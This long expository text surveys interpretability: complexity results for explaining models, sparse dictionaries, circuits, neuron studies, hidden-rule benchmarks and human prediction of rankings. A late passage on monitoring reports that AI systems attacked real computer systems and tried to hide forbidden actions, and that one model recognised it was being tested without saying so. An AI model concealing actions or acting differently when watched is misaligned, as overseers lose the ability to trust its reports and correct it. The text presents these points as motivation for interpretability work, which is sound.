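Readers need the least context to understand weights and curves, but these show only how a prediction changes when a feature changes. Leaves and rules give actual predictions, but a single leaf doesn't show the effect of changing a feature, because the changed case may end up in a different leaf.

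Researchers who want both kinds of answer can train several models on the same data. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) does this with DNA and RNA sequences, and reduces each model to ten features to keep it readable. It uses trees to find features that matter only in a particular context, and additive models to show how the prediction changes across a feature's range.

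## Whether knowing the parts is enough to know the whole

Modular understanding would be more useful if people could build it into an understanding of the whole model. This seems possible in principle, because someone who knows all the parts and how they combine has all the information there is. But using that information to answer questions can still be very hard.

Suppose six yes/no features are worth 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2 points. One rule accepts applicants with at least 9 points, and another accepts applicants with at most 9. Both rules are easy to understand, but to find out whether they ever accept the same applicant, a reader has to look for a combination of the six numbers that adds up to exactly 9. Both 4 + 5 and 3 + 4 + 2 work. If the rules use 13 instead of 9, no combination works, but to be sure, the reader has to rule out all 64 combinations, and with 100 features there would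 be about 10³⁰ of them.

### Polynomial time, NP-complete problems and counting

Computer scientists call this the *subset-sum problem*. They classify problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. With n² steps, doubling the number of features quadruples the work. Trying every combination of n features takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra feature doubles the work.

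Subset-sum belongs to *NP*, the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. In the example, the proof is the combination 4 + 5, which is easy to check however long it took to find. Subset-sum is also *NP-complete*, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. If a "no" has the quickly checkable proof instead, the hardest problems are *coNP-complete*. An example is whether the two rules *never* accept the same applicant, since a single applicant accepted by both proves the answer is "no". The hardest problems in a class called Σ₂ are probably harder still, because even checking a proposed answer can be coNP-complete.

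The answer to a *counting problem* is the number of solutions, which is two in the example with 9 points. Anyone who knows this number also knows whether it is zero, so counting is at least as hard as the yes/no question. The hardest counting problems are *#P-complete*.

Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem or proved the conjecture that none exists, known as P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) said in November 2026 that he was 96% confident in the conjecture. He had lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and raised it slightly after both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The results below on which questions are hard all depend on unproved assumptions of this kind.

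### Three questions about a prediction

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, based a definition of interpretability on these classes. For a given question, one type of model is more interpretable than another if the question falls into an easier class for the first type than for the second. They studied models with yes/no features and yes/no answers, and asked three main questions. Take the rule that accepts anyone with at least 9 points, and an applicant who has 12 points from the features worth 3, 4 and 5:

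- *Smallest change*: how few features have to change for the answer to change? One is enough, because without the feature worth 5 the applicant has only 7 points.
- *Smallest sufficient reason*: how few of the applicant's feature values guarantee the answer, whatever the other values are? Two are enough, because the features worth 4 and 5 already add up to 9.
- *Counting completions*: if we know only some of the features, how many ways of filling in the others lead to acceptance? For an applicant without the features worth 34 and 12, six of the 16 combinations of the other four do.

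The table shows how hard these questions are, along with the simpler task of checking whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model with a threshold | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂-complete |
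| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Linear models make the first three questions easy because a program can rank the features by how strongly each supports the answer. For the applicant with 12 points, the ranking starts with 5, 4 and 3. To find the smallest change, the program changes features from the top of the ranking until the answer changes. To find the smallest sufficient reason, it fixes features from the top until even the least favourable values of the others can't change the answer. As in the two-corner check for monotonic models, checking an extreme case makes it unnecessary to check the others. This doesn't work for counting, because the program has to find how many combinations reach the threshold, not just whether the worst one does.

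Counting the accepted inputs is easy in a tree because each input reaches exactly one leaf. With ten yes/no features, a leaf reached after three questions covers 2⁷ = 128 inputs, so the program only has to add up the inputs in the accepting leaves. The smallest sufficient reason is harder to find. The fixed features have to rule out every leaf with the opposite answer, and a fixed feature rules out a leaf when the applicant's value differs from the one on the path to that leaf. One feature may rule out several leaves, so finding the fewest features that rule out all of them can mean trying a huge number of combinations.

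Whether a tree or a linear model is more interpretable depends on the task. Linear models are more interpretable for finding the smallest sufficient reason, and trees are more interpretable for counting.

Neural networks are harder than trees for every question in the table, and harder than linear models for all but counting. They can be hard to analyze even when each unit is easy to understand. Barceló and colleagues show that a unit can compute a simple logical operation. With inputs of 0 or 1, a unit that computes x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 and replaces negative results with 0 outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1, which is a logical "and". A unit that computes 1 − x is a logical "not". These two operations are enough to build any logical formula, and deciding whether a formula can ever be true is NP-complete. Someone could therefore label every unit in such a network correctly and still be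 unable to tell whether any input makes the network output 1.

All these questions are hard even for networks with only a few layers, so the table doesn't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Using a finer classification, Barceló and colleagues showed that the smallest change is easier to find in networks with six layers than in networks with 36. This result depends on a further unproved assumption and applies only if the weights have few digits.

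### Ensembles of simple models

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* by Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) examines ensembles of easily understood models that vote on the answer. The researchers proved that making each model tiny does not, in general, keep the ensemble understandable.

Suppose 199 small decision trees vote on whether to accept an applicant, and the majority wins. Ninety-nine of the trees accept everyone. Each of the other 100 has three questions and accepts only one combination of answers. If even one of those 100 trees accepts an applicant, the applicant has 100 votes and wins. The ensemble therefore accepts everyone only if the 100 accepted combinations together cover every possible applicant. When the number of trees is not fixed, checking this is coNP-complete, even though each tree is trivial to read. Trees with a single split are an exception, because their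 votes add up to one graph per feature.

Reducing the number of models helps with trees but not with linear models. With just two linear models, it is already hard to find the smallest change or check a sufficient reason. The proof uses subset-sum and reverses the two rules above. One model accepts totals below a target, the other accepts totals above it, and a tied vote counts as acceptance. The ensemble therefore rejects only applicants whose total equals the target, and deciding whether such an applicant can exist is the subset-sum problem. Finding the smallest sufficient reason rises to the Σ₂ level with five linear models, and counting is already hard with one.

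With a few trees, a program can try every combination of one leaf from each tree, discard those with contradictory conditions and add up the votes for each of the rest. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 64³ = 262,144 combinations, which a computer can easily check, but 500 such trees have about 10⁹⁰³. For any fixed number of trees, the program can find the smallest change, check a sufficient reason and count completions in polynomial time. Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard because it is hard even for one tree.

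Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones if a program has to compute explanations. Someone who wants to read individual trees would prefer the shallow ones. Neither choice helps with neural networks, because several networks and a layer that counts their votes form one larger network.

Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, obtained similar results for rule lists, decision sets and ensembles of them. Many of their proofs start from the question of whether a model gives every input the same answer. To check this for a tree, a program only has to look at the leaves, but for a set of overlapping rules, it has to work out whether some input matches none of them. The researchers warn that some explanations are harder to compute for decision sets than for trees, even though a decision set's simple rules make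 it look easy to explain.

### Small weights and long weights

The result about two linear models depends on weights with many digits. For the two rules with a threshold of 9, a program doesn't need to try all 64 combinations. It can go through the weights and keep a list of the totals it can reach, dropping any above 9:

1. At the start, the only total is 0.
2. After the weight of 3, the totals are 0 and 3. The weight of 34 is too large to add any.
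3. After the weight of 4, they are 0, 3, 4 and 7. The weight of 12 is also too large.
4. After the weight of 5, they are 0, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, so the answer is yes.

The list never contains more than ten totals, 0 to 9, however many features there are. The same method works for two linear models with different weights if the program keeps pairs of totals. With 100 yes/no features and whole-number weights from −10 to 10, each total has at most 2,001 possible values. That makes at most about four million pairs, and updating them for 100 features takes about 400 million steps, which a computer can do in seconds. If the weights have 16 digits, the list can become far too long to store.

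A pair of scoring systems with small points therefore doesn't have this problem. For a single linear model, Barceló and colleagues proved that small whole-number weights also make counting easy. Even when the weights have many digits, a program can quickly approximate the count as closely as desired, which is not possible for neural networks.

Small weights do not make counting easy when many linear models vote. Ten models with 2,001 possible totals each have about 10³³ combinations of totals. Bassan and colleagues proved that counting remains #P-hard even with small whole-number weights when the ensemble can have any number of models.

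### One prediction and all predictions

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) found that whether one prediction is easier to explain than a model's behaviour on all inputs depends on the model. They defined a *global sufficient reason* as a set of features whose values determine the model's output for every input, regardless of the other features.

| Model | Smallest sufficient reason for one prediction | Smallest global sufficient reason |
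|---|---|---|
| Linear model with a threshold | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂-complete | coNP-complete |

A single prediction can have a huge number of sufficient reasons from which no feature can be dropped, and a program may have to search among them for the smallest. The whole model has only one such reason, the set of all features that can change the answer for at least one input. In a tree, a feature belongs to this set if two leaves with opposite answers have paths that conflict on that feature and no other. A computer can quickly check all 523,776 pairs of leaves in a tree with 1,024 leaves.

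In a linear model, it can be hard to tell whether a feature ever affects a decision. Suppose the rule has a threshold of 14 and a seventh feature worth one point. This feature can change the decision only for applicants who have exactly 13 points without it, and no combination of the other six weights gives 13, so it never does. If the feature were the applicant's sex, an auditor could see from the weights that it counts towards the score, but would have to solve a subset-sum problem to learn that it never changes a decision.

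Strict sufficient reasons may also be too demanding to be useful. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) points out that a global sufficient reason often includes nearly all the features, because it can leave out only those that never matter. A more flexible version requires the answer to stay the same with some minimum probability, such as 90%, when the omitted features vary at random.

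Fixing one more feature can lower the probability that a single prediction stays the same when the remaining features vary. Suppose all four combinations of high or low floor and lift or no lift are equally common, and a model predicts that every flat will sell quickly except those on a high floor without a lift. For a flat on a high floor with a lift, the prediction stays the same in 75% of cases if both features vary, but in only 50% if the floor is fixed. Averaged over all flats, however, fixing the floor raises the probability from 62.5% to 75%.

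Bassan and colleagues proved that fixing another feature never lowers the average. A program can therefore start with all the features fixed and drop them one at a time as long as the average stays high enough. For trees, this takes polynomial time and finds a global set from which no feature can be dropped, while finding the corresponding set for one prediction is NP-hard. The same contrast holds for neural networks and tree ensembles if the program calculates the probabilities from a fixed dataset.

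### Additive models and the shape of their curves

A program can rank the features of an additive model the same way it ranks those of a linear model, provided it can find the highest and lowest point of each curve. The difficulty of finding these points depends on the inputs and the type of curve, according to *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025).

If each feature has only a few possible values, the program can look up every height, so finding the smallest change or the smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time for any type of curve. If a feature such as area can take any value in a range, both tasks remain easy for *splines*, which are smooth curves made of simple polynomial pieces, but become hard if a neural network or an ensemble of boosted trees produces each curve. A person may not be able to read a curve's highest point off a graph, because a graph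 drawn from 1,000 points can miss a narrow spike between two of them.

The proofs cover the worst possible curves, and most trained curves are probably much simpler. Dividing each feature into a few intervals, as many programs for additive models already do, removes the difficulty. Counting completions is hard for every type of curve, but it also becomes manageable if each feature has few values and the program rounds the model's weights.

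A predicted number can also be easier to explain than a yes-or-no prediction. *Shapley values* divide a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's effect over every order in which someone could learn the features' values. In an additive model of the prices of flats with independent features, the Shapley value of a flat's area is the height of the area curve at that point minus the curve's average height. If the features have few possible values or the curves are splines, a program can calculate this in polynomial time. If the model only outputs whether the price is above 300,000 euros, calculating the Shapley values becomes #P-complete. The curves are the same, but the threshold makes the effect of area on the answer depend on all the other features.

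### Easy for a computer, hard for a person

The main objection to this approach is that questions a computer answers easily can be hard for a person. A computer can find the smallest change for a linear model with 10,000 features almost instantly, but few people would want to rank 10,000 weights by hand. Most people in the worksheet experiment probably couldn't even calculate the output of a logistic regression with five features or fewer.

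Barceló and colleagues present their work as a test of whether a formal measure agrees with common beliefs about which models are interpretable. They don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, and they note that most other definitions refer to people and are subjective. They also point out that the ranking of models depends on which questions are chosen and that their analysis considers only the worst case.

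We can infer little about a particular model from worst-case results. A person can check all 64 combinations of six binary features, and a larger model may lack the structure that makes a question hard. Researchers already translate questions about tree ensembles into logical formulas and give them to general-purpose solvers, which can be useful on a real ensemble without being fast on every possible one.

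The objection is much weaker against the results about hard questions. A person with pencil and paper can't carry out more steps than a computer, so if no program can reliably answer a question about large models of some type in a reasonable time, no method that a person could learn and carry out by hand will either. This is true even if the person has studied every part of the model. Questions that a computer can answer easily may still be too much for people.

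How much a reader can learn about the whole from its parts depends on how the model combines them and what the reader wants to know. If a linear model predicts flat prices from features that can vary independently, a reader can use the weights and the range of each feature to work out the effect of any change and the highest and lowest prices the model can predict. Once a threshold is added, it is no longer easy to tell from the same weights how many flats pass or whether a feature with a small weight ever changes which flats pass. In a large voting ensemble, a reader may understand every tree and still not know whether the ensemble can ever output "no".

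## What counts as an understandable part of a large neural network

A person can read each tree in a set of 500 voting decision trees, even without being able to tell what the trees will do together. It isn't obvious which parts of a large neural network a person could read in the same way. A language model with 7 billion parameters is small by current standards, but reading them all at one per second, day and night, would take a person about 220 years.

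A person would learn very little from reading individual parameters, because a typical parameter connects one internal number to another, and neither has a name. Even if someone works out what a parameter does for one kind of text, it can contribute differently to many other calculations, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out. Researchers have therefore looked for larger parts that a person can describe.

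### Neurons and superposition

Most language models are *transformers*. They split text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. For each token, a long list of numbers passes through the layers, and each layer updates the list by adding to its values. *Attention* layers bring in information from earlier tokens. Other layers consist of *neurons*, units much like those in the small network for flat prices. A neuron's *activation* is the number it outputs for a particular token.

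A neuron that responded only to the names of cities would be easy to understand, but early studies found few neurons like that. According to Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the most famous counterexample was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

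The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations. Suppose a network has two neurons for three concepts:

- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- tree: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so a person who studies only that neuron sees no pattern. Later layers can still distinguish the concepts. To test for one, they multiply its two numbers by the two activations, add the results and replace a negative total with zero. For a picture of a car, the test for "car" gives 1 and the other two give 0. For a picture with both a cat and a car, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the tests give 0.5 for "cat", 0.5 for "car" and 0 for "tree". But if all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and the network detects nothing. Superposition therefore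 works only if few of the concepts occur together, which is plausible for language, since any one sentence mentions very few of the concepts a model represents.

### Sparse dictionaries

If concepts correspond to combinations of neurons, researchers can try to find the combinations. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a dictionary of them:

1. Researchers run the language model on a lot of text and record the activations at one layer. Each token gives one list of numbers, x.
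2. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list of strengths, s₁ to sₘ, one for each dictionary entry.
3. It multiplies each entry's combination of activations, dᵢ, by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild x.
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

‖x − (s₁d₁ + … + sₘdₘ)‖² + λ(s₁ + … + sₘ)

The first term measures how much the rebuilt list differs from the original. The second penalises large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, much as lasso does with weights. In the example with two neurons, a successful dictionary would have three entries, and a picture of a car would give a clearly positive strength only to the second entry. A person or another language model names an entry by reading the passages in which its strength is highest. Researchers usually call the entries *features*, although they are combinations of internal activations, not input variables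 such as the floor area.

A dictionary never rebuilds the activations perfectly, and the part it misses can matter a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with the rebuilt ones usually makes a language model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Other researchers in the discussion replied that it is hard to convert worse predictions into an equivalent amount of computing power accurately, and that an imperfect dictionary can still be useful. But someone who understood every entry in such a dictionary would understand a noticeably worse model than the one they set out to study.

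### Circuits

A list of parts doesn't explain how they work together, so researchers also study *circuits*, which are sets of connected parts that produce a particular behaviour. Two papers from March 2025 in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* examine such circuits. One introduces a method for tracing the steps a model takes in responding to a single prompt, and the other investigates Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, in a variety of contexts.

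The method uses a variant of the sparse dictionary that imitates what a layer of neurons does instead of rebuilding its activations. Researchers run one prompt and note which dictionary entries are active. They calculate how much each active entry contributes to later entries and to the answer, discard the weak contributions, and draw the rest as an *attribution graph*. A person then names the entries and groups similar ones.

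Each graph gives a local understanding of one response in terms of named parts, but a graph for a question about the capital of France doesn't show whether the model answers the same question about Peru in the same way. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that such approaches reach readable circuits by "abstracting away complex computations that are only partially understood". A circuit may therefore partly reflect the abstraction the researchers chose.

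### Networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained networks from the start to be easier to understand. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest networks. Each neuron then has just a few connections, which makes it hard for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

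The networks learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one task, the network has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other unit frozen at its average activation. The circuit had to reach an error of 0.15, the score of a model that always gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the units in a circuit, the network did much worse at the task.

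The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections, and works in two steps:

1. At the opening mark, one neuron detects that there is a quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
2. When the text needs closing, an attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's number. The sign of this number determines which mark the network predicts.

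A person can follow all of this and remember it. Another circuit, with seven units and four connections, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute this average, so the network would fail to register that it was inside a nested list. The full network did fail in this way, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. The researchers had predicted a mistake they hadn't seen before, which is strong evidence that they understood the mechanism.

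The explanations took a lot of work for what they covered. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day of one researcher's time on each. At that rate, all 20 tasks would take about four working weeks, and they are a tiny part of predicting Python code. A circuit also doesn't fully explain the parts it uses. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Only some of its units had the same meaning throughout the training data.

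Even single parameters can be interpretable in sparse networks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tested one of OpenAI's sparse networks, a sparse and a dense network trained on simple stories, and a dense language model with 70 million parameters. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse networks could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. This is fair, but it makes the total share of interpretable weights look more impressive than it is, because a zero is a missing connection.

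Gao and colleagues do not expect these sparse networks to replace ordinary ones. The sparse networks are extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers have not yet been able to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. The researchers have also tried training a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with extra layers that translate between the two sets of activations, but the results are preliminary.

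### Second thoughts about neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, audited Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By this count, about 90% had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many neurons that looked like arbitrary mixtures had apparently grown from one pattern into related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and Cammarata treats them as a rough guide.

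Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, though the contexts alone would look like a strange mixture of computer security and religion. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained to do so.

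These results weaken the claim that neurons are poor parts, but a network of readable neurons can still have too many to follow. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the most active neurons in each layer of a language model. According to a summary by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in use raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. At 320 neurons per layer, a model with 40 such layers would still use 12,800 neurons for every token.

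The number of neurons needed also grows with the size of the model. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token. Better modular understanding of large models therefore doesn't bring holistic understanding much closer.

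### Recovering a hidden decision tree

For most large networks, nobody knows the correct explanation, so it is hard to tell whether a tool has found it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training language models to follow rules that the researchers had chosen. Each of their 720 models was based on a 2-billion-parameter language model and made yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten features, such as the car's year and brand. The hidden rule was a random decision tree one to four levels deep. The researchers kept only models that followed their tree in more than 95% of cases.

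A larger language model then received ten decisions, along with the output of one interpretability tool, and wrote down the rule it inferred. Another model applied this rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of the hidden model's decisions that the inferred rule predicted correctly, for models that had not learned to explain themselves. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Depth of tree | Ten decisions only | With relevance patching | With a sparse dictionary | With circuit tracing |
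|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 92.3 |
| 2 | 83.9 | 90.4 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| 3 | 64.5 | 70.9 | 65.9 | 65.0 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 60.8 | 58.0 | 57.2 |

*Relevance patching* estimates how strongly each feature pushes the answer towards yes or no. It helped at every depth, while sparse dictionaries and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the likely reason was a difference in the scores. Those from relevance patching mostly reflected whether a feature was part of the hidden rule, while those from the sparse dictionary were no better than chance at separating features that mattered from those that didn't.

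A tree of depth four has 16 leaves, so ten decisions can't cover them all, and no one could work out the whole rule from those decisions alone. The tools had access to the network's internals and could have supplied what was missing, but they mostly didn't. The experiment shows that a rule small enough to fit on a card can be very hard to recover once it is inside a network. Because it used language models as readers, it doesn't show how well people would have done with the same outputs.

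The percentages also overstate how easy the rules were to recover. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, ran relevance patching five times on each of two such models. All five runs found the first model's rule, which was to buy any car from 2010 or earlier. None found the second model's rule, a decision tree of depth three that used fuel economy, interior and horsepower. The best attempt predicted 87% of that model's decisions correctly, but it relied on price, which the tree didn't use, and left out horsepower.

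Some of the deeper trees were also simpler than they looked, because the researchers had filled in the leaves at random and both answers to a question sometimes led to the same decision. Wang and colleagues checked 20 trees of each depth. A single feature was enough to reproduce every test decision for ten of the depth-two trees and two of the depth-three trees. The scores at these depths therefore include some rules that were no harder than a single question.

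How researchers train a test model also affects the results. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models with the same rules but a gentler method that preserved more of their general abilities. For one depth-three model, this raised the accuracy of the *logit lens*, a tool that turns internal activations into lists of words, from 56% to 76%. A tool that fails on one artificial model may work better on another that makes the same decisions.

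### From complete accounts to useful ones

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team was now prioritizing research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's main aim had been to fully understand neural networks by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, building holistic understanding from modular understanding.

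Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time. Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating internal activity into text looks more tractable. Anthropic already uses such translations in its monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

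Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI.

The original argument for complete accounts dates from 2021, when *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. It suggested that this could help explain current safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in models that nobody has built yet (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). Partial methods can't easily do the same. A monitor may catch a model deceiving someone, but it can't establish that the model will never do so on an input nobody has tried. The bracket circuit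 shows the advantage on a small scale, because researchers could use the mechanism to predict a failure before they tested for it. If Cammarata is right about neurons, part of the earlier difficulty came from poor tools and from looking for the wrong parts.

The first objection to explaining a large network unit by unit is the amount of work. It took a day to explain nine connections in a network that researchers had specially trained to be readable. AI agents can now do much of this work, and Goodfire already uses them to describe neurons, but people then need a way to use far more explanations than they can read. Even a complete and correct set of explanations might not answer the most important questions. For example, determining whether any input can produce a certain output is a hard problem for neural networks in general, however well someone understands the units. Large models also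 change every few months, so a slow analysis may describe a model that nobody uses any more.

The laboratories' decisions are weak evidence that complete accounts are impossible, since urgent problems would justify the change even if the older programme were going well. Better evidence is that the circuits people have fully explained have around ten connections, while large models have billions. A partial account is often enough to investigate one incident, but guaranteeing how a model behaves on all inputs would take an account much closer to complete, which nobody has for a large language model.

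### Descriptions from a second model

Anthropic researchers published one way to translate activations into text in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026). They start with two copies of the language model they want to study. The first copy receives a list of activations and describes it in ordinary language. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt list is close to the original. The method works like a sparse autoencoder, with text in place of the feature strengths.

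This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. In principle, the first copy could use wording that helps the second but means nothing to a person, or add plausible but wrong details. Still, the descriptions became more informative during training, and they often revealed things the model could have inferred from the conversation, such as a user's occupation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

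The *Jacobian lens* is a simpler alternative that lists words for the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that it applies one fixed linear calculation at each layer, so there is no second model that could introduce false information. But a person has to guess how the words fit together, and noise in the calculation can produce misleading words.

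How much a person can understand from a machine-written description depends on whether they can test it. Suppose a description reads "the user is probably a nurse". If researchers change the activations so that the description becomes "the user is probably a pilot", and the model's answers change to suit a pilot, they have good reason to believe the original description. They then understand something about one internal state, much as a doctor can learn from a radiologist's report without being able to read the scan. This understanding is real but local. They can't tell from the description which parts of the network produced the state, or use it to step through any of the calculation.

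Descriptions of neurons come closer to modular understanding, even when a machine writes them, because each one applies to every input. A person can test a description by using it to predict which new sentences will activate the neuron. Given a million descriptions, they could test a few hundred chosen at random to estimate how many are reliable, then look up others as needed. They would understand the parts they had looked up, but most of the model would remain unfamiliar.

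## Understanding a model without following its computation

People can often predict what a complex program will do without knowing anything about its parts. Someone who knows that a program sorts photos into cats and dogs can predict most of its answers by looking at the photos, even though a brain and a neural network probably recognise cats in very different ways. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) found that people predicted some rankings by a large language model much better than a ranking by a simple word count.

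### Predicting how a program ranks posts

The theory behind the study is that people can predict a program accurately if and only if it meets three criteria:

- *Available*: the concept behind the output comes readily to mind in that setting. In a social media feed, popularity does, but the number of bananas the author ate that day doesn't.
- *Compact*: people can treat the concept as one unit, like a chunk in memory. A program that picks out ten unrelated dog breeds fails this test.
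- *Aligned*: the program applies the concept as the person would. A program that often mistakes cats for dogs fails. (In AI safety, "aligned" usually refers to a system's goals and values instead.)

Each of the 1,250 participants studied one of 25 ways of ranking political posts from Twitter/X. They first saw 12 posts, six from near the top of the ranking and six from near the bottom, and could add more. They saw each post's text, date and numbers of likes, views, replies and retweets, but nobody told them what determined the order. They practised on ten pairs of posts with feedback, then predicted which post would rank higher in each of 30 more pairs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time on average.

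The table shows ten of the 25 rankings.

| Ranking | How the program computes it | Criterion it fails | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likes | Reads a number | None | At least 79.6% |
| Most recent | Reads a date | None | At least 79.6% |
| Severe toxicity | Neural network that detects toxic text | None | At least 79.6% |
| Writing quality | Ratings by the language model GPT-4o | None | At least 79.6% |
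| Factual style | Ratings by GPT-4o | None | At least 79.6% |
| Mentions of time | Ratings by GPT-4o | Available | Just over 60% |
| First-person pronouns | Counts words | Available | About 60% or less |
| Commas as a share of punctuation | Counts and divides | Available | About 60% or less |
| (Likes − 20 × retweets) / views | Short formula | Compact | About 60% or less |
| Most likes, with some posts swapped at random | Reads a number, then swaps | Aligned | Just over 60% |

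On average, people answered 85% of questions correctly when a ranking met all three criteria and 54% when it didn't. Meeting only one or two of the criteria gave no significant advantage.

People could predict GPT-4o's ratings of writing quality and factual style, but were not much better than chance at predicting its ratings of how much a post mentioned time. The same model produced all these ratings with the same kind of computation, so the difference must come from the concepts. A program can count pronouns with only a few lines of code, yet people could hardly predict the result. This is good evidence that the complexity of a computation doesn't determine how hard its results are to predict. In the apartment-price experiments, too, people who saw all eight weights of a linear model were worse at guessing its predictions than people who saw none.

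### Finding the rule and applying it

Participants in the study had trouble finding the rule behind their ranking, but the study doesn't show that simple rules are hard to understand once someone explains them. Anyone who learns that a program counts words like "I" and "my" can predict its rankings almost perfectly. Participants who described their ranking's rule completely correctly answered 97.5% of the questions correctly on average. But only 133 of the 1,250 described the rule correctly or nearly so, and 125 of them had a ranking that met all three criteria. Participants tended to look for familiar rules, and 44% of those whose ranking had nothing to do with likes, views or similar numbers thought that it did. A bank that publishes its scoring formula removes the difficulty of finding the rule, although customers may still struggle with the arithmetic.

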